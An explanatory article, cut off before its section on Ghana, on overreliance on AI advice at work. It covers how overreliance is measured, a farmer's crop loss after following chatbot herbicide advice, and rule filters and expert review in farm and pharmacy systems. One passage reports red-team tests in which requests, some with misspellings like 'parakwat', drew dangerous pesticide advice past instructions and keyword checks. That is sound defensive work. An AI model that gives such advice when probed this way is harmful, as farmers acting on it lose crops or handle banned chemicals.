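# Overreliance on AI decision support at work, and whether domain-knowledge filters reduce it

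## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Decision support is software that recommends an action or assesses a case while a person makes the decision. Physicians use it to diagnose patients, and farmers use it to choose sprays. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language, offer something similar to anyone with a phone. Overreliance is following a system's advice when that advice is wrong. Psychologists began to document it among airline pilots in the early 1990s, and it has since appeared in hospitals, in law offices and on farms.

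In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, from Chuzhou in eastern China, asked a chatbot how to rid his sesame of weeds and insects. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), the chatbot gave him a complete plan for spraying two herbicides and two insecticides from the air. Wu followed it, and the next day his seedlings were dying along with the weeds. He lost 150 mu of sesame, about 25 acres. One of the herbicides, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* notes that sesame is also a broadleaf plant.

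Wu had used the app for more than a year. He had doubted it at first, but its advice on when to spray and fertilize had been good, and he came to follow it completely. He told reporters that a single reminder to be careful would have prevented the loss. The app did show one in small print at the top of the conversation screen, but he had never noticed it.

### The terms

Underreliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting a system's advice when the advice is right. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* because people's trust in a system may not match their reliance on it. A farmer may distrust a chatbot and still spray what it recommends because he has no time to ask anyone else.

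Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, take the idea from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as Wu did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter clearly shows that the plane is off its planned altitude.

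Jovchevski and colleagues use the term automation bias only when evidence against the advice was within reach. Overreliance is broader because it covers anyone who follows wrong advice, including people who had no way of knowing better. Wu could have found out, since pesticide dealers near his farm knew that fomesafen should not be used on sesame. His case therefore looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence. In the strong form, people see that evidence and defer to the machine anyway.

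Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It can go on for a long time without causing harm. Someone who stops checking a system that happens to be right all season is complacent but has not yet overrelied on it. One view is that people become complacent because they check reliable systems less.

### Four outcomes, and what agreement leaves out

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or reject it.

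| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance can be measured by the acceptance rate for wrong advice, which is the share of wrong recommendations shown to users that they follow. Users' overall rate of agreement with the system does not measure overreliance, because it also counts the right recommendations they follow. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One agronomist follows the 900 right ones and rejects the 100 wrong ones. A colleague follows all 100 wrong ones and 800 of the right ones. Both agree with the system 90% of the time, but the acceptance rate for wrong advice is 0% for the first agronomist and 100% for the second.

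Agreement is also a flawed measure because people often reach the same answer as the system on their own. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues examined four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, and found final agreement with the AI as high as 81%. To see how much of this the AI had caused, they also compared agreement before and after the clinicians saw its output. The largest shift on their index of this change was 0.27, among people reading X-rays. In the MRI study, clinicians tended to stick to their first judgments, including wrong ones that the AI could have corrected.

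Average accuracy is no better as a measure of overreliance, because it can rise while some people abandon right answers for wrong ones, as long as more people switch from wrong to right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and accuracy was the most common measure.

### Planting errors

Measuring the acceptance rate for wrong advice requires examples of wrong advice, and researchers can get these most reliably by creating them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early flight-simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist included an instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The comparison matters because some pilots will shut down the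 wrong engine even without misleading automation.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built a simulated medical assistant designed to diagnose about 71% of cases correctly. Each doctor diagnosed 30 patients, saw the assistant's suggestion for each one, and could then change the diagnosis. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when they had just reported high trust in it, and 8% when their trust was lower.

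Experimenters who plant errors know the correct answer in every case and can include as many errors as the statistics require, but the conditions differ from those of real work. An assistant that is wrong nearly three times in ten keeps its users alert, whereas a good diagnostic model may be wrong only once in forty cases, and its users may have stopped looking for errors. The doctors in this experiment also learned after every case whether the assistant had been right, which at work can take months or never happen. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers rather than professionals.

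### Comparing decisions before and after advice

The more common design has people decide alone, then shows them the advice and lets them revise. Twenty of the same 22 experiments used it. If the decision is a number, the experimenter can calculate how far the person moved, a quantity known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the advice. An agronomist who plans 120 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, sees a recommendation of 160 and settles on 150 has moved 30 of the 40 kilograms, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice, and general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54%. The measure shows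 how much advice influenced a decision, whether or not the advice was correct.

To measure overreliance, researchers must know which advice was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, an LLM-based assistant that retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses them to answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

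The rate of overreliance depends on which decisions are counted. In 48 decisions the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those, or 35%, the physician gave up the right answer. The other six reversals seem to have happened when CORA was right, which is odd but possible. Subtracting from the published counts gives another 44 decisions in which CORA and the physician both began wrong, and none of these ended right. If they are included, physicians finished with a wrong answer in 61 of the 92 decisions where the advice was wrong, or 66%.

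Both figures are valid, but they use different definitions of overreliance. The older definition, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, counts every wrong decision made after wrong advice. A newer one, from Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, excludes cases where the person was wrong before seeing the advice, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. The newer definition is better at isolating errors caused by the advice, but it misses physicians who were unsure of a wrong initial answer and might have looked it up if the advice hadn't seemed to confirm it. The older one may overcount here, because in some of those 44 decisions the physician may have chosen a different wrong answer from CORA's.

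The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, and to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. These are shares of all cases, unlike the 35% among the dermatologists, whose 17 reversals were 2.3% of all 736 decisions. In a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist did harm by adopting the error. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. A rate over all decisions falls whenever the system makes fewer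 errors, even if its users still accept every error.

The before-and-after design has weaknesses that changing the denominator does not fix. It makes people answer the question before they see the advice, whereas Wu, like most people who ask a chatbot, asked because he had no answer yet. Designers sometimes add this step to reduce overreliance, so an experiment that includes it may understate the problem. The long gap between estimates in the pathology study is also a problem, because an expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes replace a good first estimate with a worse one even without advice. Some of the 7% may reflect this.

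### Auditing real records

Records from daily work avoid the artificial setting. Ibrahim and colleagues have done the nearest thing to a broad audit so far, using 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They used three language models to label reports in which people relied on an AI without adequate checking. They kept the label only where all three models agreed, and one of the researchers validated the results. Such incidents have made up a sustained share of the total over the past decade.

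Incident reports can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate, because nobody files one when a farmer rejects bad advice, or follows it and the crop survives. A hospital's own logs are more useful because they can hold every recommendation and what the clinician did with it. But they seldom contain the decision the clinician would have made alone, and someone has to establish afterward which recommendations were wrong. Omission errors are even harder to find, since a log of recommendations has no entry for a warning the system failed to give. Outside researchers often cannot see such data at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists limited access to real-world interaction data among the main gaps in the evidence.

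The measures above all assume that a person accepts or rejects one piece of advice at a time, which makes them hard to apply to conversations with LLMs. Wu's plan named four products, and when he confronted the chatbot, its reply attributed the death of the sesame to only one of them. An auditor could count the plan as one wrong recommendation that Wu followed, or as four recommendations, three acceptable and one harmful.

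### Filters and expert review

A domain-knowledge filter automatically blocks, corrects or flags AI advice that breaks a rule or limit from the relevant field, such as a ceiling on nitrogen per hectare or a list of the pesticides approved for each crop. Wu's app seems to have had no such filter. A customer service employee explained that it has no knowledge base of its own and assembles its answers from public information on the internet. A filter that matched herbicides to crops could have blocked the fomesafen recommendation before Wu saw it, but it would not have caught a permitted product recommended in the wrong week. Remaining errors are wrong recommendations that pass the filter and reach the user.

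Expert review means that a qualified person approves, changes or rejects AI advice before anyone uses it. Wu could have got such a review by phone. A second Chinese report, 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), identifies the app as Doubao. It quotes staff of the province's agricultural hotline as saying that its agronomists answer questions about pesticides and crop disease, and that township technicians can visit the field. Unlike a filter, a reviewer can notice things that no one wrote down as a rule. However, a reviewer can also overrely on the AI's advice.

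### Two meanings of "reducing overreliance"

People who promise to reduce overreliance may mean that fewer wrong actions will result, or that users will follow a smaller share of the wrong advice they see. These are separate quantities, and the first depends on the second:

wrong actions = recommendations × share that are wrong × acceptance rate for wrong advice

In the earlier example of a system that makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, users who follow half of the wrong ones take 50 wrong actions (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50). If better checking cut the acceptance rate from 50% to 25%, they would take 25 wrong actions, and overreliance would fall in both senses. But the number of wrong actions also falls if fewer wrong recommendations reach users, even though users may accept them as readily as before, or more readily. Someone who counts only wrong actions cannot tell these cases apart.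 Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a filter also changes the acceptance rate, by testing whether people check screened advice less.

A low acceptance rate is not good in itself. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right, a user who rejects all of them has an acceptance rate of zero for wrong advice, but has also rejected 900 right ones.

There are roughly five views on what to do about overreliance. One is that software should screen the advice against the rules of the field before anyone sees it. Another is that an expert should have to approve the advice before anyone acts on it. A more pessimistic view, which grew out of research on pilots, is that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so better advice brings some danger of its own. A fourth is that people should change how they check, for instance by committing to an answer before they see the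 machine's. The fifth is that rejecting good advice does more harm than accepting bad advice.

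## The view that advice should be screened by the rules of the field

The main argument for domain-knowledge filters is that people cannot follow wrong advice that never reaches them, whatever the reason for their overreliance. Wu's trust in his chatbot, for instance, would have done no harm if a filter had blocked the herbicide advice. Training and warnings have to work on each user every time, whereas a filter does not depend on the user, so it also protects people who cannot check the advice themselves.

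Software also applies a rule the same way to the first and last cases of the day, which people do not. Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) reports unpublished research by Daniel Tawfik, a pediatrician there, who found that a healthcare provider's risk of error rises by about 3% for every five hours of work, and also rises when providers work four or more days in a row. Automatic checks are also fast. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisory system for Bengali-speaking farmers whose dosage check typically takes about five milliseconds, so it can cover every answer instead of a sample.

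A filter can also reduce wrong actions even if it makes users less careful. Suppose users follow two thirds of the wrong advice they see, close to the higher of the two figures for the dermatology physicians. At worst, a filter would lead them to stop checking and follow all the wrong advice that remained. If it removed more than a third of the wrong advice, they would still take fewer wrong actions than before. Where people already reject most wrong advice, a filter has to remove more of it to guarantee a benefit. For the doctors who accepted 26% of misdiagnoses when their trust was high, it would have to remove more than 74%. These are worst cases, and they assume that people keep asking the system the same questions.

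Software that applies farming rules is much older than LLMs. *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI* (Gakhar, Koo and colleagues, 2026) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, such as COMAX for cotton and POMME for apple orchards, which turned specialists' knowledge into decision rules. Capturing that knowledge was expensive, and the systems handled unexpected weather and pests badly. An LLM can respond to almost any question in ordinary language, but its answer reads just as smoothly when the dose is wrong. Designers of filters want the LLM to handle the language and the rules to limit what it can recommend.

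### Where rules can act

Designers can apply domain knowledge at several points between the question and the answer. Strictly speaking, only a check on the advice itself is a filter, but applying domain knowledge earlier leaves fewer errors for the filter to catch.

KrishokTech first checks the farmer's question. Of 200 treatment questions the team collected from farmers, 30 did not name a crop. When the crop is missing, the system asks for it before searching. If a question concerns certain dangerous chemicals, the system refers the farmer to a telephone helpline instead of answering.

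The field's rules can next be applied to the text the model receives. KrishokTech retrieves five passages at a time from a collection of about 2,100, drawn from the guidance of Bangladeshi agricultural institutions. In a test with 400 deliberately difficult queries, 146 of the retrieved sets (36.5%) included a passage about the wrong crop. Giving the search the correct crop reduced this to 121, and removing passages that mention only other crops reduced it to zero. However, the zero depends on the filter's own list of crop names. When the team read 30 of the sets, they found four with crops missing from that list, including carrot and sweet potato.

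Domain knowledge can also shape the model during training. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on facts that farming experts had verified, after removing any answer that recommended a banned pesticide.

Another approach is to limit what the system may propose. For example, a designer can set a range for a week's nitrogen and have the software choose an amount within it. Some systems also run the whole plan through a crop simulator to estimate its effect on the harvest.

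Finally, software can check the finished draft. KrishokTech compares every dose with the retrieved passage and with a permitted range, and deletes the sentence if they do not support the dose. When Reza and colleagues inserted 118 wrong doses into 38 verified answers, the check removed 114 of them and rejected none of the original answers. It covers only doses, so a sentence that recommends the wrong herbicide without giving a dose would pass. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Ghana that checks pesticide registration and growth stage as well as dosage before an expert sees the draft.

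Models do not follow instructions reliably enough for instructions alone to enforce the rules, although that would be the simpler approach. Reza and colleagues tried 280 requests designed to draw out dangerous advice. The requests succeeded 147 times under neutral instructions and 30 times under instructions to be careful. A separate check on the wording of the request would have stopped 17 of those 30 before the model ran. The check would have missed the other 13, but it works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

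### AgroLLM

AgroLLM uses rules both to select text for the model and to check the draft. Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues (2026), in *AgroLLM*, built it to answer questions from farmers, students and trainee farm advisers. Its rules come from 19 textbooks and technical guides, about 5,300 pages in all. Software searches the text for telltale phrases and grammatical patterns, with an LLM's help, and extracts three things:

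- **Concepts**, such as soil nitrogen. The system keeps only those that match an entry in the farming vocabulary of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.
- **Causal rules**, which the software finds by looking for patterns like "if X then Y". It keeps a rule if its confidence score is above 0.65.
- **Numerical limits**, which come from ranges and thresholds in the text. One of them classes soil with less than 20 milligrams of nitrogen per kilogram as deficient.

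Software extracted the numerical limits from textbooks, and people checked a random 10% of them against the sources. An error in the unchecked 90% could create a rule that blocks good advice or lets bad advice through.

When someone asks a question, AgroLLM finds the ten passages closest to it in meaning. It discards any that contradict a causal rule or belong to a different branch of farming, and ranks the rest. The LLM receives the best three, along with up to three relevant rules, and writes a draft. If no passage is close enough, the LLM answers from its training and the system displays a notice that the answer has limited support.

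A checker then extracts the numbers and causal claims from the draft. It looks for numbers outside their limits, claims that contradict a causal rule, biologically impossible states and timing errors. It allows numbers to miss a limit by about 5%, but it treats any claim that contradicts a causal rule as a violation. If the checker finds a problem, it returns the draft to the LLM, names the broken rule and asks for a revision. The LLM gets up to three attempts. A designer still has to decide what the user should see if the third attempt also fails. KrishokTech avoids that decision by deleting the offending sentence instead of asking for a new one.

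Ravindran and colleagues tested AgroLLM on 504 questions. Some came straight from textbooks, while others were paraphrased, badly worded or needed outside information. Three subject specialists scored the answers. The best model, ChatGPT-4o mini, was 95.2% accurate with the rules and 93.6% accurate with retrieval alone.

| Model | Accuracy with retrieval alone | Accuracy with retrieval and rules | Reduction in wrong answers |
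|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.8% | 76.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 88.8% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 95.2% | 25% |

The paper reports gains of 1.7 to 4.07 percentage points, but these are relative increases, and the actual gains are 1.6 to 3.0 points. For ChatGPT-4o mini, the gain is about eight questions out of 504. Chance might explain a gain that small in one model, but it is less likely to explain why all three improved. The test may also somewhat overstate the rules' benefit, because agreement with them was one of the four qualities the specialists scored, and the same textbooks supplied both the rules and many of the reference answers. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that the rules correct.

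The rules look more effective by another measure, since sending drafts back for revision corrected 78% to 86% of the numerical and causal inconsistencies. This is hard to reconcile with the modest gain in accuracy. Numerical violations and impossible states made up 59% of the errors in the answers from retrieval alone, so correcting 78% of them should have cut total errors by nearly half, but the total fell by a quarter at most. The two sets of figures may be based on different ways of counting errors. Many revised answers may also have satisfied the rules and still been wrong.

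The test measured the quality of the answers and involved no users, so it does not show whether farmers would follow a larger or smaller share of the wrong answers that remained. Ravindran and colleagues state that they did not evaluate AgroLLM as a decision-support tool.

### What rules catch and miss

In one of the team's examples, the question was how much nitrogen to apply to wheat at early tillering, the stage when a young plant puts out side shoots. The first draft recommended 350 kilograms per hectare. The checker returned it because it exceeded a maximum of 300. The revised answer recommended 40 to 80 kilograms, adjusted for the nitrogen already in the soil and the expected rainfall.

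If the first draft had recommended 280, the checker would have passed it because it is under 300, even though it is at least three and a half times the right amount. With the 5% tolerance, the checker might pass anything up to 315. In the original case, the maximum of 300 only ruled out 350, and the LLM then happened to produce a good figure on its second attempt. If it had produced 280, the revision would still have counted as a success under the rule.

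A narrower rule would catch more errors. If the limit for wheat at early tillering were 80 kilograms, the checker would stop 280 as well. But somebody would have to write and maintain separate limits for every crop and growth stage, and probably for different soils and climates. That brings back the work of capturing knowledge, which held back the expert systems of the 1980s. Narrow limits also block some correct advice, for instance when a field needs more nitrogen than usual.

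The example suggests that rules work well when comparing the advice with a stored fact is enough to reveal an error, but badly when recognizing the error takes knowledge of the particular field or patient, or when the stored fact is wrong.

| Type of error | Example | Does a rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A vegetation index of 1.3, on a scale that ends at 1 | Yes |
| Banned | A pesticide that the country prohibits | Yes, if the list is current and the software recognizes the name |
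| Out of range | 350 kg of nitrogen per hectare, against a limit of 300 | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong for this case | 280 kg where 40 to 80 is right | Only if the rule is specific enough |
| Omission | A spraying plan that leaves out a necessary precaution | Only if a rule requires that item |
| Error that matches an outdated rule | A product that lost its approval after someone compiled the list | No |

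Even a ban works only if the software recognizes what it prohibits. Farmers who type Bengali in Latin letters may write the herbicide paraquat as "parakwat". Reza and colleagues wrote 85 high-risk requests with phonetic spellings, mixed language or indirect wording. A check that covered only formal English and Bengali script stopped one of them. After the team added the variants, it stopped all 85. But the team had written the requests itself, and a spelling it had not anticipated could still get through.

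Plausible errors are harder to catch because the rule usually lacks the information that would expose them. To block advice to spray a permitted herbicide in the wrong week, software would need the crop's growth stage, the weather forecast, and a rule that connects the two.

When advice leaves something out, the checker may have no sentence to examine. Singh and colleagues broke expert answers to farmers' questions into single facts and counted how many of them a model's answers contained. GPT-4o mini's answers contained 26.2% of the facts before it was trained on curated facts and 50.3% afterward. Not every missing fact would have led to harm, but a check for wrong statements could have passed all of those answers despite the omissions.

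An outdated rule is worse than no rule if it makes people think that someone has checked the advice. AgroLLM's sources include books from 2000, 2003 and 2004, which may still be sound on how nitrogen behaves in soil but can't show which pesticides regulators have since withdrawn. The right rule can also depend on the place. Singh and colleagues found that recommendations for rice pests differ between Bihar in India and western Kenya, partly because the regulations differ. Outdated guidance is easy to replace in the software once a person notices that it has changed. KrishokTech's maintainers can replace a passage and rebuild the index in a fraction of a second without retraining the model.

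### Testing a plan in a crop simulator

A simulator can catch some plausible-looking errors that fixed limits miss, because it calculates what a plan would do in a particular field and season. APSIM, a crop simulator dating from the 1990s, calculates daily how a crop responds to weather, soil and management. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) connects APSIM to an LLM that plans a whole season of maize. The LLM proposes a sowing date, a schedule for fertilizer and irrigation, and other steps such as mulching. APSIM returns the predicted yield and the crop's water and nitrogen stress, and the LLM revises the plan up to four times.

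The team simulated ten seasons, from 2015 to 2024, in Mandya, a semi-arid part of southern India. Yields averaged 8,110 kilograms per hectare under the standard local guidance and 9,262, or 14% more, under the best version of Agri-SAGE, in which the LLM compared three strategies before choosing one. In the drought year of 2019, the guidance set sowing for mid-June, and the crop reached its most sensitive stage when the drought was at its worst. Agri-SAGE moved sowing to May 15 and raised the simulated yield from 7,022 to 8,825 kilograms per hectare. A filter that compared plans with the standard guidance would have approved the June date and might have rejected the May one.

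However, Agri-SAGE revised its plans using the actual weather of the whole season, which nobody knows at sowing time. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, removed this advantage. It issues new advice every week, using the weather up to that day and a simulated seven-day forecast with errors added. It fills in the rest of the season from the most similar past year.

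An LLM sets limits on the week's nitrogen and irrigation based on the crop's stage, the soil, the weather and passages from the farming literature. An optimizer then tries many plans within those limits and simulates each one in APSIM to find the most profitable. Over 11 simulated seasons, maize yields averaged 15% higher than under the standard guidance in an irrigated region and 22% higher in a rain-fed one.

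Charan and colleagues then removed the limits to test their effect. In the simulation for 2019, the optimizer applied 6,062 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and about 6,000 millimeters of irrigation water in the first week. The plan looked profitable under the expected weather, but under the actual weather more than half of the nitrogen washed out of the soil and the season ended in a loss of $2,887 per hectare. Without the limits, average profit over the 11 seasons fell by 76%. A crude rule like AgroLLM's maximum of 300 kilograms would have stopped the 2019 plan.

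Fixed limits taken from the regional guidance did far better than no limits. Simulated profit was 2.5% higher than with the LLM's limits, but environmental costs were 20% higher and some doses were impractical, such as 2.8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, which is too little to spread. Most of the financial protection seems to have come from having any reasonable limit. Unlike fixed limits, the LLM's limits adapt to the week and the field, but the LLM can set them wrongly, which reintroduces a risk that filters are supposed to remove.

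Neither team ran a field trial. APSIM both selected the plans and graded them, so a flaw in the simulator could make a bad plan look good at both stages. The simulations also covered only some of the decisions a farmer has to make. Neither system tested herbicides or insecticides, so neither would have saved Wu's sesame.

### Medication directions in an online pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy has applied rules of this kind to real orders. Its technicians retype doctors' directions in a standard form that patients can understand, and a pharmacist verifies the result before the medicine goes out. Even a small error can be dangerous, since a patient who takes a weekly dose of methotrexate every day can die. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC, a system they built to suggest the standard wording to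 the technician.

MEDIC first tidies the doctor's text with hundreds of rules from pharmacists. A small language model then picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency, and the software assembles them into a sentence with the help of a medication catalog. Five guardrails can stop the process at this point. MEDIC withholds its suggestion in the following cases:

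- A part conflicts with the catalog, as when the verb is "apply" and the medicine is a tablet.
- The model has extracted more than one value for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

Three of the five guardrails catch omissions. The designers could state in advance what a medication direction must include because it has a fixed set of parts, which a farmer's question about weeds does not. The catalog is also updated with new drug records every day, so outdated rules are less of a problem than in a system built from textbooks.

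The guardrails withheld suggestions in about 20% of cases, a figure the team rounded to the nearest multiple of 20 for confidentiality. The team compared MEDIC with a larger model that was trained on 1.5 million past directions and had no guardrails. Reviewers checked 1,200 prescriptions and counted the suggestions that would have caused a near-miss, an error that a pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient. The larger model produced 1.51 times as many of these suggestions as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many in the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC produced fewer overall because it made no suggestion in the hard cases, where the larger model often produced wrong directions with high confidence scores.

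When Amazon Pharmacy replaced an older system with MEDIC, near-misses involving directions fell by 33%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the pharmacy could have contributed. The measure is also hard to interpret as evidence about overreliance, because near-misses are errors that pharmacists caught, and the count would also fall if they caught fewer of them. Technicians' adoption of suggestions rose by 28.5%, and their edits to adopted suggestions fell by 44.3%. Either better suggestions or less careful checking could explain these changes. Pais and colleagues had no direct patient feedback, which might have shown how many errors reached patients.

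MEDIC's guardrails check the wording of a direction, not the choice of treatment, so they would not stop a wrong drug prescribed in clear and complete terms. In *Using AI to improve medication safety*, a commentary on this use of LLMs, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) argued that reducing patients' medication errors will take interventions that go further. Researchers have since tried LLMs on broader tasks. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied one as decision support in 16 clinical specialties. Tawfik, who has worked with one of MEDIC's designers on other projects, still wants a person involved, because a pharmacist may notice important things that an AI system cannot.

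## The view that an expert should review the advice

Tawfik's reason for keeping a pharmacist involved applies well beyond pharmacies, because rules leave out much of what an expert knows about a case. For example, England's national fertilizer guide, RB209, sets nitrogen rates for wheat by fixed classes of soil and rainfall. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six commercial wheat fields for which the guide recommended 190 to 210 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while the most profitable rates ranged from 10 to 322.

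Accurate advice can also be unhelpful. In *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, Koo, Devare and King describe an early test of ChatGPT on weed control for cassava farmers in Nigeria. The answers contained no technical errors, but some ignored the crop's growth stage and others recommended materials that small farmers might not be able to afford. A filter would have blocked none of these answers, but a local adviser would know what farmers can afford.

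There is some direct evidence that review removes errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which review by clinicians cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Where an expert reviews every recommendation, the formula for wrong actions needs another factor:

wrong actions = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones the reviewer approves × share of those the user follows

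Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer approves 20 of the wrong ones. Even if farmers follow everything they receive, they take 20 wrong actions instead of 100. The case for review therefore depends on how much wrong advice reviewers approve, which few studies measure. Two recent farm systems, which combine rules with review, show what this process can catch and how hard it is to tell what it misses.

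### Wheat fertilizer in England

Wang and colleagues built a system that plans a winter wheat crop's nitrogen at sowing and revises the plan as the season goes on. A statistical model makes the original plan. It predicts the yield with 0, 144 and 288 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, fits a curve to the three predictions, and looks for the amount of nitrogen, N, that maximizes

Y(N) − (ρ ÷ 1000) × N

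Here Y(N) is the predicted yield in tonnes per hectare, and ρ is the number of kilograms of grain needed to pay for one kilogram of nitrogen. The best rate is the one above which more nitrogen costs more than the extra grain is worth. A small error in the slope of the curve can move that rate by tens of kilograms, so the software also pulls each prediction toward a long-run average.

The system uses the LLM later, between February and May, when farmers spread most of the fertilizer. The farmer describes what has changed in ordinary language, such as a broken spreader or a smaller budget. The LLM receives this message with the current plan and a summary of the weather, and proposes a new schedule. It may move, split or reduce doses, but the total may not exceed the original seasonal figure, and no dose may exceed a limit the farmer has set. An agronomist confirms, changes or rejects the proposal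 before it goes back to the farmer.

In the 2025–26 season, Wang and colleagues used the system on two commercial farms and in two field trials, and logged 18 events that led to a proposed change.

| Reason for the change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 6 | Waterlogged soil kept machinery off the field in February |
| Machinery | 4 | The farm could not apply more than 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare at once |
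| Cost or budget | 4 | Manure and slurry replaced some of the bagged fertilizer |
| Grain protein | 3 | The crop needed nitrogen late in the season to reach its protein target |
| LLM error | 1 | The LLM treated milling wheat as feed wheat |

Seventeen of the changes began with something the original model could not take into account. The other was a mistake by the LLM, which applied the reasoning for feed wheat to a farm growing milling wheat. Millers typically want wheat with at least 13% protein, and late nitrogen helps the grain reach it, whereas feed wheat has no such target. The agronomist caught the error, and the farm's plan was restored the same day.

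The faulty proposal, like all the others, was within the seasonal nitrogen limit. The limit stops only plans that use too much nitrogen, and someone who mistakes milling wheat for feed wheat is more likely to use too little or leave out the late dose. A rule requiring a late dose for every milling crop might have caught the error, but somebody would have had to foresee the confusion to write it, while the agronomist only had to know what the farm was growing.

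This one interception shows that review can catch an error that a rule misses. It can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the agronomist approved. Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the agronomist changed the other proposals.

In 2024–25, the researchers compared crops grown under the original plan, without LLM adjustments, with crops grown under agronomists' usual programs at five sites. Yields did not differ significantly at any site, but protein was lower at all five, and the difference was statistically significant at four. The following season, they tested the adjusted plans in two trials.

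| | Trial 1, adjusted plan | Trial 1, usual program | Trial 2, adjusted plan | Trial 2, usual program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | 220 | 290 | 210 | 240 |
| Yield (tonnes per hectare) | 6.28 | 6.14 | 6.72 | 6.90 |
| Grain protein | 12.90% | 13.33% | 14.16% | 13.90% |

The adjusted plans used 24% less nitrogen in the first trial and 12.5% less in the second, with no significant difference in yield or protein. But each treatment had only four plots per trial, so a real loss could have gone unnoticed. In the first trial, protein under the adjusted plan fell just short of the millers' 13% threshold, which could cost a farmer the higher price for milling wheat.

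Protein may have held up better than in the previous season because the adjusted plans kept a late nitrogen dose of 40 to 45 kilograms per hectare. The smaller cut in nitrogen or the move to different fields may also explain the difference. No plot received the LLM's adjustments without the agronomist's review, so the trials cannot show how much the review contributed.

The earlier results also show that an expert's usual practice is an imperfect standard for judging a plan. At one site in 2024–25, the usual program applied 320 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, compared with 197 in the system's plan. The extra 123 kilograms did not significantly increase yield, and the grain from both treatments met the protein standard. A reviewer who adjusted the plan toward normal practice would have wasted fertilizer. The experts' recommendation was better the year before, when an early version of the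 model recommended 18% more nitrogen than they did and the extra nitrogen did not increase yield.

### Pesticide advice in Ghana

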